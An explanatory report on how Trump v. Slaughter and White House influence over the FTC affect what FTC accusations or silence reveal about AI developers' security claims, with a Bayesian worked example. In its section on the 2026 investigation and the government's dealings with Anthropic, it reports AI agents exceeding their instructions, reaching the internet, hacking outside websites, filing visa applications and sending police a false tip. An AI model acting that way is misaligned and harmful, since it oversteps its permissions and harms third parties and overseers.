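Supporters of the decision argue that it made powerful officials answerable to voters. Caruso (2026) writes in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that the old law produced officials who set policy and brought cases with no meaningful check on their power. Caruso works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which often sues federal agencies. The claim goes too far, because presidents chose the commissioners and the chair, Congress controlled the FTC's funding, and courts could overturn its orders. But voters had no direct way to remove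 a commissioner who used the office's powers badly.

Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, points out that the ruling benefits any president, not only Trump. A Democratic president could dismiss every Republican on the FTC on the first day in office. That makes the decision less partisan than its critics sometimes suggest, but it could also make the agency less consistent, and a company under investigation might try to delay until the next election.

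Academic critics focus on how broadly the Court's reasoning could apply. *A President Unbound*, a California Law Review essay, argues that the Court has embraced the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power. The essay acknowledges that the full implications are unclear but predicts that the president will have more unchecked power. Gillian Metzger, who teaches administrative law at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language is exceptionally broad and could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees.

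### What still protects the FTC

The party-balance rule still applies, but it only limits how many commissioners can come from one party. The president can dismiss everyone from the other party and leave their seats empty, as Trump has done, and the FTC Act lets the remaining members use all the agency's powers. A president who wants a full commission must still accept some members from outside the largest party, but could dismiss them at will too.

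A seven-year term no longer guarantees a commissioner time in office that could extend past the president's own. It now only determines when the seat comes up for renewal.

Senate confirmation matters more than either of these rules, because the president cannot fill a seat permanently without it. Senators can reject an unqualified nominee or ask for promises about independence, but they cannot stop the president from dismissing a commissioner they have confirmed. If they refuse to confirm a replacement, the president's remaining appointees run the agency.

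Congress could strengthen these rules without protecting commissioners from dismissal, although the president could veto the bill. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. Either rule would make it harder for a president to use the FTC against a disfavoured company, but wouldn't stop a president from shielding a favoured one, because a commission without enough members cannot sue.

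A company can still ask independent judges with life tenure to overturn an FTC order, which is a real safeguard against a false accusation. Courts offer much less protection when the FTC chooses not to act. In Slaughter's case, Roberts cited an earlier ruling that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers, so a judge will rarely order the FTC to open a case it does not want.

### The FTC's in-house judges

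When a company contests a case in a trial inside the FTC, the commissioners make the agency's final decision before the case reaches those courts. Since June 2026, the president has been able to dismiss them at will. Gorsuch wrote that agencies can still judge disputes in-house, but that they now do so under the White House.

The Slaughter decision did not settle whether the FTC's trials before its own administrative law judges are constitutional, which is the issue in *Intuit v. FTC*. The software company challenged a 2024 FTC order against its advertisements for free tax filing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not seek fines for fraud before its own judges, because the defendants had a right to a jury. The FTC can answer that its orders in deception cases normally carry no fine for a first offence. The Slaughter decision gives companies a further argument,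 since according to the Congressional Research Service it may also affect administrative law judges' protections against dismissal.

If companies won this argument, the FTC would lose a forum it knows well and its main route to refunds for deceptive security claims. It could still ask a federal court to order a developer to stop making such a claim. A finding against the developer might then be more credible, because the president cannot dismiss the judge who heard the technical evidence.

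### The staff

Civil servants, not commissioners, examine a developer's logs, and the law still gives most of them considerable protection against dismissal. Since 1886, the Court has allowed Congress to protect some lower officials. The majority did not discuss these protections, but Sotomayor saw little in its reasoning that would limit it to the heads of agencies. Roberts approved of Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the lowest officers up to the president. According to Sotomayor, the government's own lawyer accepted at oral argument that his reasoning also applied to lower-ranking officers and perhaps to career staff.

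The administration has also found a way to weaken the protection without a court ruling. The civil-service law doesn't protect certain policy-making and confidential posts, and Gorsuch cited a 2026 regulation that extends this exception to tens of thousands more positions, some of them in independent agencies. The exception seems unlikely to cover a junior engineer who searches access records, but it might cover the head of the Office of Technology or a senior technologist who advises commissioners on whether to sue.

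An engineer with job protection can report an unwelcome finding in a memo with little fear of dismissal. But only the commissioners can vote to publish that finding as a complaint, and they no longer have the same protection.

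## How can the White House steer FTC cases, and has it done so?

The White House can steer FTC cases by choosing who runs the agency, controlling how it spends its money and telling it which subjects matter. In the clearest AI example, the FTC cancelled its 2024 consent order with Rytr, a writing service, after the White House called for a review of such orders. No public evidence shows that President Trump has ordered the FTC to open or drop a particular investigation. But the FTC's chairman has said he would follow the president's lawful orders, and the agency has no commissioner from outside the president's party who could object.

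### Who runs the FTC now

The Commission has two members, Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, and three empty seats. A third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, left to become the chief federal prosecutor in Utah. Trump nominated David MacNeil, who runs the car accessories company WeatherTech, but withdrew the nomination in November 2026 and chose Chris Mufarrige instead. Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* that the Senate had scheduled Mufarrige's hearing for 1 December and that the administration was rushing to get nominees confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

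Mufarrige would be the third Republican commissioner, the most the law allows. He already leads the Bureau of Consumer Protection, which would investigate a false AI security claim, so he would be in charge of such a case while waiting for a promotion that depends on the president. That gives him a reason not to displease the White House, though it isn't evidence that he has changed any decision to please it.

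### Appointments, dismissals and the choice of chair

A president who appoints commissioners with the same views rarely needs to give them instructions. This kind of influence is the hardest to detect, because the record looks the same whether a commissioner drops a case out of conviction or under pressure.

The president also chooses the chair, who directs the staff and the budget between votes. A chair who dislikes an investigation can move its best people to other work without asking the other commissioners. The president can demote the chair to ordinary commissioner and, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, can dismiss any commissioner outright.

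At a Senate hearing in April 2026, a senator asked Ferguson and Meador whether they would leave without resisting if a Democratic president dismissed them in 2029, and both said yes (Lima-Strong, 2026). They apply the same standard to both parties, but their answers also suggest that neither would resist if Trump dismissed them over a case.

### The February 2025 executive order

A month before he dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Trump signed an order on agencies that Congress had designed to be independent. *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025) states that their officials remain subject to his "ongoing supervision and control". The table lists the order's main provisions and what each could mean for a case about an AI security claim.

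| What the order provides | Possible effect on an AI security case |
|---|---|
| The White House budget office reviews agencies' spending and may bar money for particular activities, within the law | It could block the hiring of outside security experts |
| The legal opinions of the president and the attorney general bind all employees | If they decided that safety frameworks are not claims to consumers, FTC lawyers could not argue otherwise in court |
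| Chairs regularly consult the budget office and two White House policy councils | The chair could learn early that the White House dislikes a case |
| The budget office sets performance standards for agency heads and reports on them to the president | Commissioners could suffer for bringing a case that does not fit the president's goals |
| A White House office reviews significant regulations before publication | It could stop a general rule on AI security, but a lawsuit against one company is not a regulation |

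Each agency must also create the post of White House liaison, in a category of government jobs reserved for political appointees.

The power over spending matters most for technically difficult cases. FTC lawyers can compare a developer's sales brochure with its risk report at almost no extra cost. To examine whether state hackers could steal model weights, the FTC would need outside specialists, and the budget office could refuse to release money for them. The office could cite a respectable reason, such as saving money, and outsiders would not know whether it had meant to protect the developer.

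The order gives the White House no formal right to approve a complaint before the FTC files it, and the budget office's restrictions must comply with Congress's funding laws for the agency. The order also exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy, which the Supreme Court treated as special 16 months later.

### Orders and budgets that set priorities

Other orders from Trump name subjects for the FTC to work on, including event tickets and products falsely claimed to be made in America. Ferguson told senators in April that the FTC had brought three "Made in USA" cases that week and had made ticket cases a priority, in line with the president's orders. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI models.

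It is normal for the White House to choose publicly which subjects the FTC should pursue, and voters can judge the choice. But the choice also affects cases that no order mentions, because when a smaller staff works on tickets and labels, fewer people are left to check AI developers' security claims.

The White House can also influence the FTC through its budget. The FTC asked Congress for its 2027 funding to "effectively pursue President Trump's agenda". Its two examples of the president's priorities were stopping "Big Tech censorship" and protecting children from deceptive health claims about the treatment of gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel when their sex and gender identity differ. In Senate testimony, the FTC described itself as often being the "tip of the spear" for the administration. These statements show that the agency itself, and not only its critics, describes its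 work as serving the president. They don't show that any case lacked merit, and the FTC has a reason to flatter the White House because it needs its support for the budget.

### Has the White House asked for particular cases?

At the April hearing, Senator Andy Kim asked Ferguson whether Trump or anyone in the administration had asked him to take up or decline a case. Ferguson said no. Kim then asked what he would do if the president told him to rule a certain way, and Ferguson replied, "I follow lawful orders of the President of the United States".

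Senator Ed Markey asked more broadly whether Ferguson had ever discussed a specific investigation, merger or enforcement decision with anyone at the White House. Ferguson said that he had discussed "policy questions" before the FTC with the relevant advisers, and that he would not reveal his conversations with the president. He gave the same answer when Markey asked again. Markey also complained that the agency had blacked out much of Ferguson's January calendar.

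The two replies are consistent, since Ferguson could discuss a case without anyone asking him for a result. But they don't rule out the kind of contact that matters most, which is a hint. An adviser could tell the chairman that the administration is counting on a developer for a military project, and the chairman would understand, without being asked, that the White House wanted him to drop the case.

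Ferguson's promise to obey only lawful orders also gives less protection than it seems to. It would rule out obeying an order to accuse a developer without evidence, but usually not an order to leave a developer alone, because the FTC may lawfully decline to bring almost any case.

### What the FTC lost with its minority commissioners

Ferguson's record is good evidence of what a minority commissioner can do. President Biden appointed him to a Republican seat in 2024, and he told the Senate that he wrote dozens of dissents in that role. Four days before Trump took office, Ferguson (2025) complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which was about a closed meeting, that the outgoing majority was still pushing its agenda through in its final hours. He could warn the public because he worked inside the agency and knew what it was considering.

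A minority commissioner cannot open an investigation or win a vote alone, but can read the staff's recommendation, question the engineers and lawyers who wrote it, and compare it with the majority's decision. If the staff found that a developer had lied about its security and the majority refused to sue, the minority commissioner would know. The commissioner could not publish the developer's confidential records but might still be able to publicly disagree with the decision, and the majority would have to take that possibility into account.

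Senator Maria Cantwell told the April hearing that Rebecca Slaughter had objected to a settlement that required no refunds or penalties from the dating companies Match and OkCupid. As an outsider, Slaughter could criticise the published terms but could no longer ask the staff whether they had recommended tougher ones.

Cantwell also said that the FTC had dropped a pricing case against Pepsi shortly after the company made a major contribution to Trump. The timing alone does not show that the contribution influenced the decision, and Ferguson had opposed the case when the previous majority filed it in January 2025. The FTC had no Democratic commissioner who could have read the file and said whether the evidence was weak, so the public has only Cantwell's suspicion and Ferguson's account to go on.

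Ferguson told senators that dissent helps when a majority is departing from the law, but that the FTC under Trump has not had that problem. Meador likewise denied that having commissioners from only one party harms the agency's work. But a majority that had gone wrong would probably say the same, which is why the law never let the majority decide whether it needed dissenters.

### Rytr

Rytr sells more than 40 AI writing tools, one of which used to write product reviews from a few keywords. In September 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, alleged that this tool made up specific details, so its reviews would almost certainly be false if anyone posted them. Rytr's records showed that some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The FTC charged Rytr with unfairness and with giving others the means to deceive consumers. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned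 it from offering any service for generating reviews.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that Rytr had not said anything false. He accepted that a supplier can be liable for helping others to deceive, but only in limited circumstances. It can be liable if it provides false marketing material that others repeat, or if it sells something with no real honest use, such as the boards that shops once bought to run illegal lotteries. If a product has both honest and dishonest uses, he argued, the supplier must know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will use it to deceive, because otherwise the FTC could sue pencil makers.

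He also noted that the complaint did not identify a single published false review from Rytr. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that the FTC should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would be very unlikely to accept.

The missing review was a serious gap in the FTC's case. Ferguson is less convincing on what Rytr knew, because a company whose customer generates thousands of reviews has some reason to wonder what they are for. But the FTC had not accused Rytr of knowing about any deception, so he was right that the complaint as written did not prove deception.

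The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for a review of all FTC orders and for the agency to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) reports that the review covered more than a dozen orders and injunctions. On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

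The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* opens with Trump's AI policy, then turns to what Rytr did. Its legal section repeats the objections from 2024 and adds that the complaint did not show substantial harm to consumers or that any harm outweighed the tool's benefits, both of which an unfairness charge requires. The FTC's political finding, that the old order unduly burdened innovation, depends entirely on its legal finding that Rytr had broken no law, which it took to mean that the order protected nobody. The FTC did not estimate the burden, which was probably small because Rytr had already stopped offering the review tool by the time of Ferguson's dissent.

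Ferguson's legal opinion was his own, since he published it six weeks before Trump won the election and ten months before the plan appeared. But the White House's instruction explains the timing of the FTC's action better than his opinion does, because Republicans had controlled the Commission since March 2025 and had left the order alone. In the title of its press release, the FTC said it was acting "in Response to" the plan, as Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* notes. The FTC also wrote that the plan "requires" the review, although Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) described the plan's contents as recommendations.

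Nobody involved had a reason to defend the 2024 order. Rytr consented to its cancellation and waived formal notice, which let the FTC skip the company's 30-day response period. Both commissioners who decided the matter agreed. Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya had been in the majority that brought the case, and they could have published the best argument for keeping the order if they had still been on the commission.

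The reversal is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a false security claim, because the case against Rytr concerned what its customers might write, whereas a security claim is the developer's own statement. In the same document, the FTC promised to keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about their AI, and it finalized its order against Workado a month after the plan came out.

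However, Ferguson described this work to the Senate as stopping false claims by AI companies "in the application layer", which usually means firms that build products on other companies' models. He may not have meant to exclude the developers of those models. He also said that the FTC must not become a general regulator of AI, and a chairman who wanted to avoid a case about model weights could call the case an attempt to regulate AI security.

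The plan called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to make sure that none relied on legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. Bloomberg Law reported that Microsoft stood to gain from the review. This instruction could matter more than the plan's instruction about orders, because the FTC can close an investigation without telling the public that it existed, whereas it had to publish its reasons for cancelling Rytr's order.

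### Media Matters and the medical groups

In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, reported that the social network X had shown companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Several large advertisers stopped advertising on X. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand about possible advertising boycotts, and Media Matters sued.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025 while the lawsuit continued. She found that the FTC had probably retaliated for reporting protected by the First Amendment. She based this partly on hostile remarks by Ferguson and people he later hired. In October an appeals court declined to suspend her order while the FTC appealed.

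The FTC's legal theory relies on the rule that competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing not to deal with someone, and the agency is investigating whether advertisers did this to conservative publishers. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its rival IPG, the FTC made Omnicom promise not to join coordinated action against media companies over their viewpoints. But the theory fits advertising firms much better than a group that published an article about them.

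The investigations of medical groups concern what the groups have said about treating minors with gender dysphoria. One of the groups, the American Academy of Pediatrics, has also challenged the FTC's demand in court. Markey pointed out that an annual report covering more than six million consumer complaints from 2024 did not mention such care. Ferguson and Meador replied that thousands of people had complained when the FTC asked for comments on the subject.

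Neither number proves much. An agency that asks for complaints about a politically divisive subject will get them. The lack of earlier complaints doesn't make an investigation improper, and the FTC's data-security cases seldom begin with consumer complaints either. The FTC's budget request is better evidence of the agency's motive, because it lists this work among the steps taken to carry out Trump's priorities.

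Markey went further and accused Ferguson of opening investigations whenever Trump names an enemy. The FTC's targets do overlap with Trump's opponents, but they would also overlap if Ferguson simply shared the president's views. The difference hardly matters to the target, which has to spend time and money responding to a demand for documents even if the FTC never brings a case.

The ruling for Media Matters shows that courts can protect a target during an investigation. An AI developer that had criticised the president could make the same argument. That argument would be harder to win if the developer had also published a doubtful security claim, because the FTC could then point to a legitimate reason for its questions.

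### Cases against large companies

The FTC under Ferguson has also pursued cases against some of the country's largest companies. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion (a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) to settle charges about its Prime subscriptions. Khan's FTC had filed the case in 2023, and the new leadership could have settled it cheaply. The agency took its monopoly case against Meta to trial and appealed after losing. It has also sued Uber, Live Nation and Dollar General over alleged deception.

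These cases are good evidence that size and wealth don't protect a company from the FTC. Amazon and Meta had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and those donations didn't protect them either. An AI developer could not safely assume that the FTC would ignore a false claim just because the White House wants American AI companies to succeed.

These cases are weaker evidence of independence because most of them fit what the president wanted. He had issued an order on event tickets before the FTC sued Live Nation, and the Meta case began in his first term. Stronger evidence would be a case that the FTC pursued despite White House opposition.

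The FTC's case against Live Nation comes closest to showing independence from the president. Senator Amy Klobuchar said at the April hearing that the Justice Department had settled its own case against the company less than a month after its antitrust chief was forced out, and that reports described the president as eager to settle. Ferguson and Meador both promised to continue the FTC's case. If Trump did want to settle with Live Nation, their promise showed some independence, but he had also told the FTC to act on ticketing, so they could claim to be following his orders.

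### How independent was the FTC before?

Politicians influenced the FTC long before a president could fire its commissioners at will. Around 1980, after the agency had spent a decade pursuing ambitious consumer protection, Congress restricted its powers and briefly let its funding lapse. At the April hearing, Senator Ted Cruz repeated the usual explanation that the FTC had gone rogue and Congress brought it back under control.

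Barry Weingast and Mark Moran tested that explanation in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983). They compared the mix of FTC case types from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s with senators' voting records, as scored by a liberal campaign group. When the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC became more liberal, the agency brought more of the newer consumer cases, such as credit cases, and relatively fewer traditional ones, such as textile labeling cases. Weingast and Moran concluded that the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted, and that it got into trouble in the late 1970s because senators with different views replaced them.

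Their study shows a correlation, which could have causes other than Congress. Terry Moe argued in 1987 that they had neglected presidents and the FTC's own leaders. In *Regulatory Performance and Presidential Administration* (1982), he had found that the work of the FTC and two other commissions changed with the party in the White House. *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), by B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman, examined seven agencies around the change from President Carter to President Reagan. All seven responded to political pressure, and new appointees generally made more difference than budgets, laws or hearings.

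This research undermines the idea that the FTC used to be free of political influence. It cannot show what effect protection from dismissal had, because FTC commissioners were protected throughout. Neal Devins and David Lewis (2008), in *Not-So Independent Agencies*, suggested that the protection mainly delayed a president's control. Commissioners from the other party stayed until their terms ended, but once a president had appointed a majority, that majority tended to vote as the president's party wished.

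All these studies measure broad changes in what agencies do over months or years. But the credibility of the FTC's findings about a particular AI developer depends on whether a commissioner would refuse a request to spare or punish that company. Such requests and refusals rarely become public, so there is little systematic evidence about them. Protection from dismissal probably matters more for such requests than for broad policy, because without it the president could fire a commissioner the same day they refused.

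### Does presidential control make the FTC more accountable?

Supporters of presidential control can cite Rytr as their best example. Three unelected commissioners used a novel legal theory against a company that settled. Cruz complained at the hearing that businesses often give in because a public fight with the FTC could ruin their reputation, so courts never test the agency's theories. He added that the commissioners had not appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee for an oversight hearing in nearly six years, though Cantwell disputed this and cited one in 2021. After the country elected a new president, his appointees cancelled the order and published their reasons. On this view, the election corrected a mistake that neither the courts nor Congress would have fixed.

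Ferguson has defended the same principle since before he became chairman. In his dissent on the FTC's regulatory agenda (2024), he argued that voters had rejected heavy regulation and that the agency should change course. In an FTC statement after the dismissals in March 2025, he called the president's power to remove commissioners necessary for "democratic accountability". The FTC's ban on "deceptive" practices can reach most of the economy, so the agency makes political choices when it decides whom to sue. There is a strong argument that someone the public can vote out should answer for those choices.

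Trump did not need to dismiss anyone to reverse the Rytr order. Under the old rules, Republicans would have had a three-to-two majority once the Senate confirmed Meador in April 2025. They could have changed the agency's priorities, dropped its weaker cases and cancelled the same order. The election would still have changed FTC policy, and two Democrats would have remained to read the files and object in public.

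Voters can judge Trump for the Rytr reversal because the FTC published its decision and cited his plan as a reason. But they have no such record when the FTC closes a confidential investigation without announcing it, and Ferguson does not disclose what he and the president discuss.

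## What would an FTC accusation, or its silence, tell us about a developer?

An FTC accusation would deserve attention if it came with evidence that outsiders could check. The agency's silence is almost no evidence for or against a developer's security claim, because the FTC has never publicly challenged a frontier developer's claim about protecting its model weights. It is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over other security incidents, and it is part of a government that has its own reasons to help or hurt both companies.

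### The government's interests in frontier developers

In February 2026 the federal government barred its agencies from using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Leodex's *Trump administration freezes Anthropic's frontier AI models over export controls*. Officials objected to the limits Anthropic sets on military uses of its models, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. They had not found a breach, but a customer who saw only the words "supply-chain risk" could easily have thought that Anthropic's security was poor.

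On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company exported its Mythos and Fable models or gave any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled access to both models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

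The government cited security concerns but had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear at first what had satisfied officials. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce undersecretary, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders therefore knew that officials were worried in mid-June and less worried by July, but could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed a real weakness in between.

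The government also works with these companies. It asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord at the White House that has no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

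President Trump announced that force on 4 October. Part of its job is to keep America leading the world in AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, one of its four leaders, therefore helps the president keep American AI companies ahead while also having to decide whether the FTC should accuse some of them of deceiving their customers.

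*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that on 9 October the force's leaders publicly accused Anthropic of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and an official said its systems had not been hacked. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

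Five days later, the FTC sent Anthropic a formal demand for evidence. If the agency sues, Anthropic can argue that Chairman Ferguson had made up his mind before he saw the documents.

### The FTC's own dealings with these companies

The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023. In its civil investigative demand, the agency asked whether the company had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" or had misled people about risks such as damage to their reputations, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) reported that the agency was also examining how OpenAI collected public data and whether ChatGPT published false information.

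Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, was struck by how much of the demand concerned marketing. The FTC wanted OpenAI's public statements about what its products could do, its disclosures about their risks, and any research into how consumers understood them. The agency would need these documents for a deception case.

More than three years later, the FTC does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a decision to close the investigation, and OpenAI's customers cannot tell why. The FTC may have found nothing wrong, found something it could not prove, or moved the staff to other work. It may also have dropped the investigation for political reasons, since the White House's 2025 call for a review of investigations begun under President Biden would have covered this one. Or it may have moved the old questions into its new investigation.

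The FTC has also studied AI companies without accusing them of anything. It can do this with a 6(b) order, which compels companies to provide information for a study separate from any enforcement case. In January 2024, it opened a competition inquiry into partnerships between AI startups and larger companies, including Microsoft's with OpenAI (O'Brien, 2024, *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership*).

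In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they measure and limit harm to children and teenagers. The orders did not go to Anthropic or cover the theft of model weights, but they show that the FTC can demand internal information from several frontier developers at once, without first suspecting any of them of breaking the law.

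### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026, a day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. The companies had disclosed that some of their AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC had opened the investigation that summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator.

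The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands on 14 October. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic, which was pitching its planned stock market listing to investors that day (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

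A request for both safeguards and marketing materials is a natural first step towards a deception case, because staff can compare what a company did with what it told customers. The investigation could therefore cover claims about the security of model weights. But the incidents that have drawn attention to the investigation involved models escaping and attacking other people's systems. An investigator could learn a lot about those incidents without finding out whether a thief could break in and copy the weights.

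It is hard to say whether the investigation shows independence from the White House. The FTC opened it before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, according to Capelouto and Gold, so it was not just a reaction to that incident. It also covers companies that had just signed the president's accord. But Curi describes it as one of several steps the administration has taken to look firm with AI companies. If the president supports the investigation, it cannot show whether the FTC would pursue one against his wishes.

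The investigation is also weak evidence that either company lied, because most FTC investigations end without a case. And much of the bad news was already public, because the developers had disclosed the incidents themselves. Someone who lowered their trust in Anthropic after reading about the incidents, and lowered it again because the FTC was investigating them, would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

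### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much new evidence should change a belief. To apply it here, we need to know how likely the security claim was to be false before the FTC did anything, how often the FTC acts against false claims, and how often it wrongly acts against true ones. Nobody knows these figures, so the numbers below are invented.

Imagine 1,000 security claims, of which 300 are false. The FTC is fair but has few technical staff, so it acts against only 5% of the false claims, which is 15. It also makes mistakes and acts against 1% of the 700 true claims, which is 7. That makes 22 accusations, 15 of them correct, so the chance that an accused developer's claim is false is:

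15 / (15 + 7) = 68%

The FTC says nothing about the other 978 claims, and 285 of those are false. The chance that a claim is false when the FTC has stayed silent is:

285 / (285 + 693) = 29%

Before the FTC did anything, the chance that the developer's security claims were false was 30%. An accusation more than doubles that chance, while silence lowers it by only one percentage point because the FTC misses so many false claims.

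Now suppose the president dislikes some developers, and the FTC wrongly accuses 3% of developers with true claims instead of 1%. It still makes 15 correct accusations but now 21 wrong ones, so an accusation raises the chance that a developer's claim is false to only 42%. The table adds three versions of an agency with enough experts to catch 60% of false claims.

| Agency | Acts against false claims | Acts against true claims | Chance the claim is false after an accusation | Chance the claim is false after silence |
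|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and fair | 5% | 1% | 68% | 29% |
| Weak and hostile to the developer | 5% | 3% | 42% | 30% |
| Capable and fair | 60% | 1% | 96% | 15% |
| Capable and hostile to the developer | 60% | 3% | 90% | 15% |
| Capable but protecting the developer | 10% | 0.17% | 96% | 28% |

Silence from the capable and fair agency cuts the chance from 30% to 15%. So a lack of technical staff mainly makes silence uninformative, and hostility mainly makes accusations less believable.

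Technical staff also affect how much we can learn from an accusation, because they help the agency act against false claims more often than true ones. The weak and fair agency is five times as likely to act against a false claim as a true one, and the capable one is 60 times as likely. The same amount of hostility lowers the probability that an accused developer's claim is false from 68% to 42% if the agency is weak, but only from 96% to 90% if it is capable. The drop is smaller because the capable agency's wrongful cases are still few compared with the false claims it catches.

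The example also assumes, generously, that having few experts does not lead the weak agency to make more wrongful accusations. In practice it might, because someone who cannot read a developer's access logs could mistake an ordinary maintenance account for an intruder.

The results also depend on the initial 30%. If a developer said today that no government could steal its weights, a reader might start with a 90% chance that the claim is false, because Anthropic has written that no frontier developer can stop state attackers who use new zero-day methods. The weak agency's silence would leave that chance at about 90%. For a claim that is easy to check and risky to fake, such as holding an ISO 27001 certificate, the reader might start at 5%. An accusation from the weak and fair agency would then raise the chance only to 21%, so the reader should look at the evidence before believing the accusation.

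### Favoured companies

Political bias can also favor a developer. In the last row of the table, the agency has good investigators, but its commissioners drop five out of six cases against a developer that the president wants to protect. Silence then lowers the chance that the developer's claim is false only from 30% to 28%, so customers would learn about as little from it as if the agency had no engineers.

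An accusation against a protected developer is as convincing as one from the fair agency, because in this example the commissioners drop good and bad cases at the same rate. If they dropped the weaker cases first, the accusation would be more convincing than the fair agency's. So if the published evidence were equally thin, an FTC complaint against a company that the president had just praised would deserve more attention than one against one of his opponents.

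The difficulty is knowing which companies are in favour. In 2026 Anthropic went from a federal ban in February to export controls in June, a truce in July, a White House signing ceremony in September and an accusation of fraudulent conduct in October. An FTC investigation can last longer than that, so a developer might be out of favour when it opens and back in favour when the commissioners vote. Nobody could then be sure which row of the table to use.

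### Evidence and courts

All these figures apply to a case where the public sees only that the FTC has accused a developer. A complaint normally contains much more. If it quotes an access log showing that one engineer opened the weights alone while the developer was telling customers that two people had to approve every access, the commissioners' motives hardly matter. The developer would have to show that the log was wrong or that the FTC misread it.

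The government's two accusations against Anthropic in 2026 show the difference. After the June letter, outsiders had no published order or evidence to examine. In October the force's leaders also had political reasons to sound tough, but part of what they said was easy to believe because Anthropic, as Curi and colleagues report, published its own account confirming several incidents. The word "fraudulent" is harder to accept, because fraud normally means deceiving someone on purpose, and a model filling in forms without its developer's knowledge does not show that the developer meant to deceive anyone.

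In a case about model weights, the FTC might have to black out the details of a security weakness so that thieves could not use them. An accusation that rested on secret intelligence would be almost as hard to check as the June letter. Claims about ordinary practices, such as who approves access, are easier to discuss in public.

A court can test evidence that the public cannot see. The weak and hostile agency's accusations are right only 42% of the time. Suppose that judges uphold 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, percentages that are also invented. On average, 13.5 of the 15 correct accusations would survive, along with 4.2 of the 21 wrong ones. The chance that the developer's claim was false would rise to 76% if the FTC won and fall to about 8% if it lost. A developer that fought a politically motivated case and won would therefore look more trustworthy than before.

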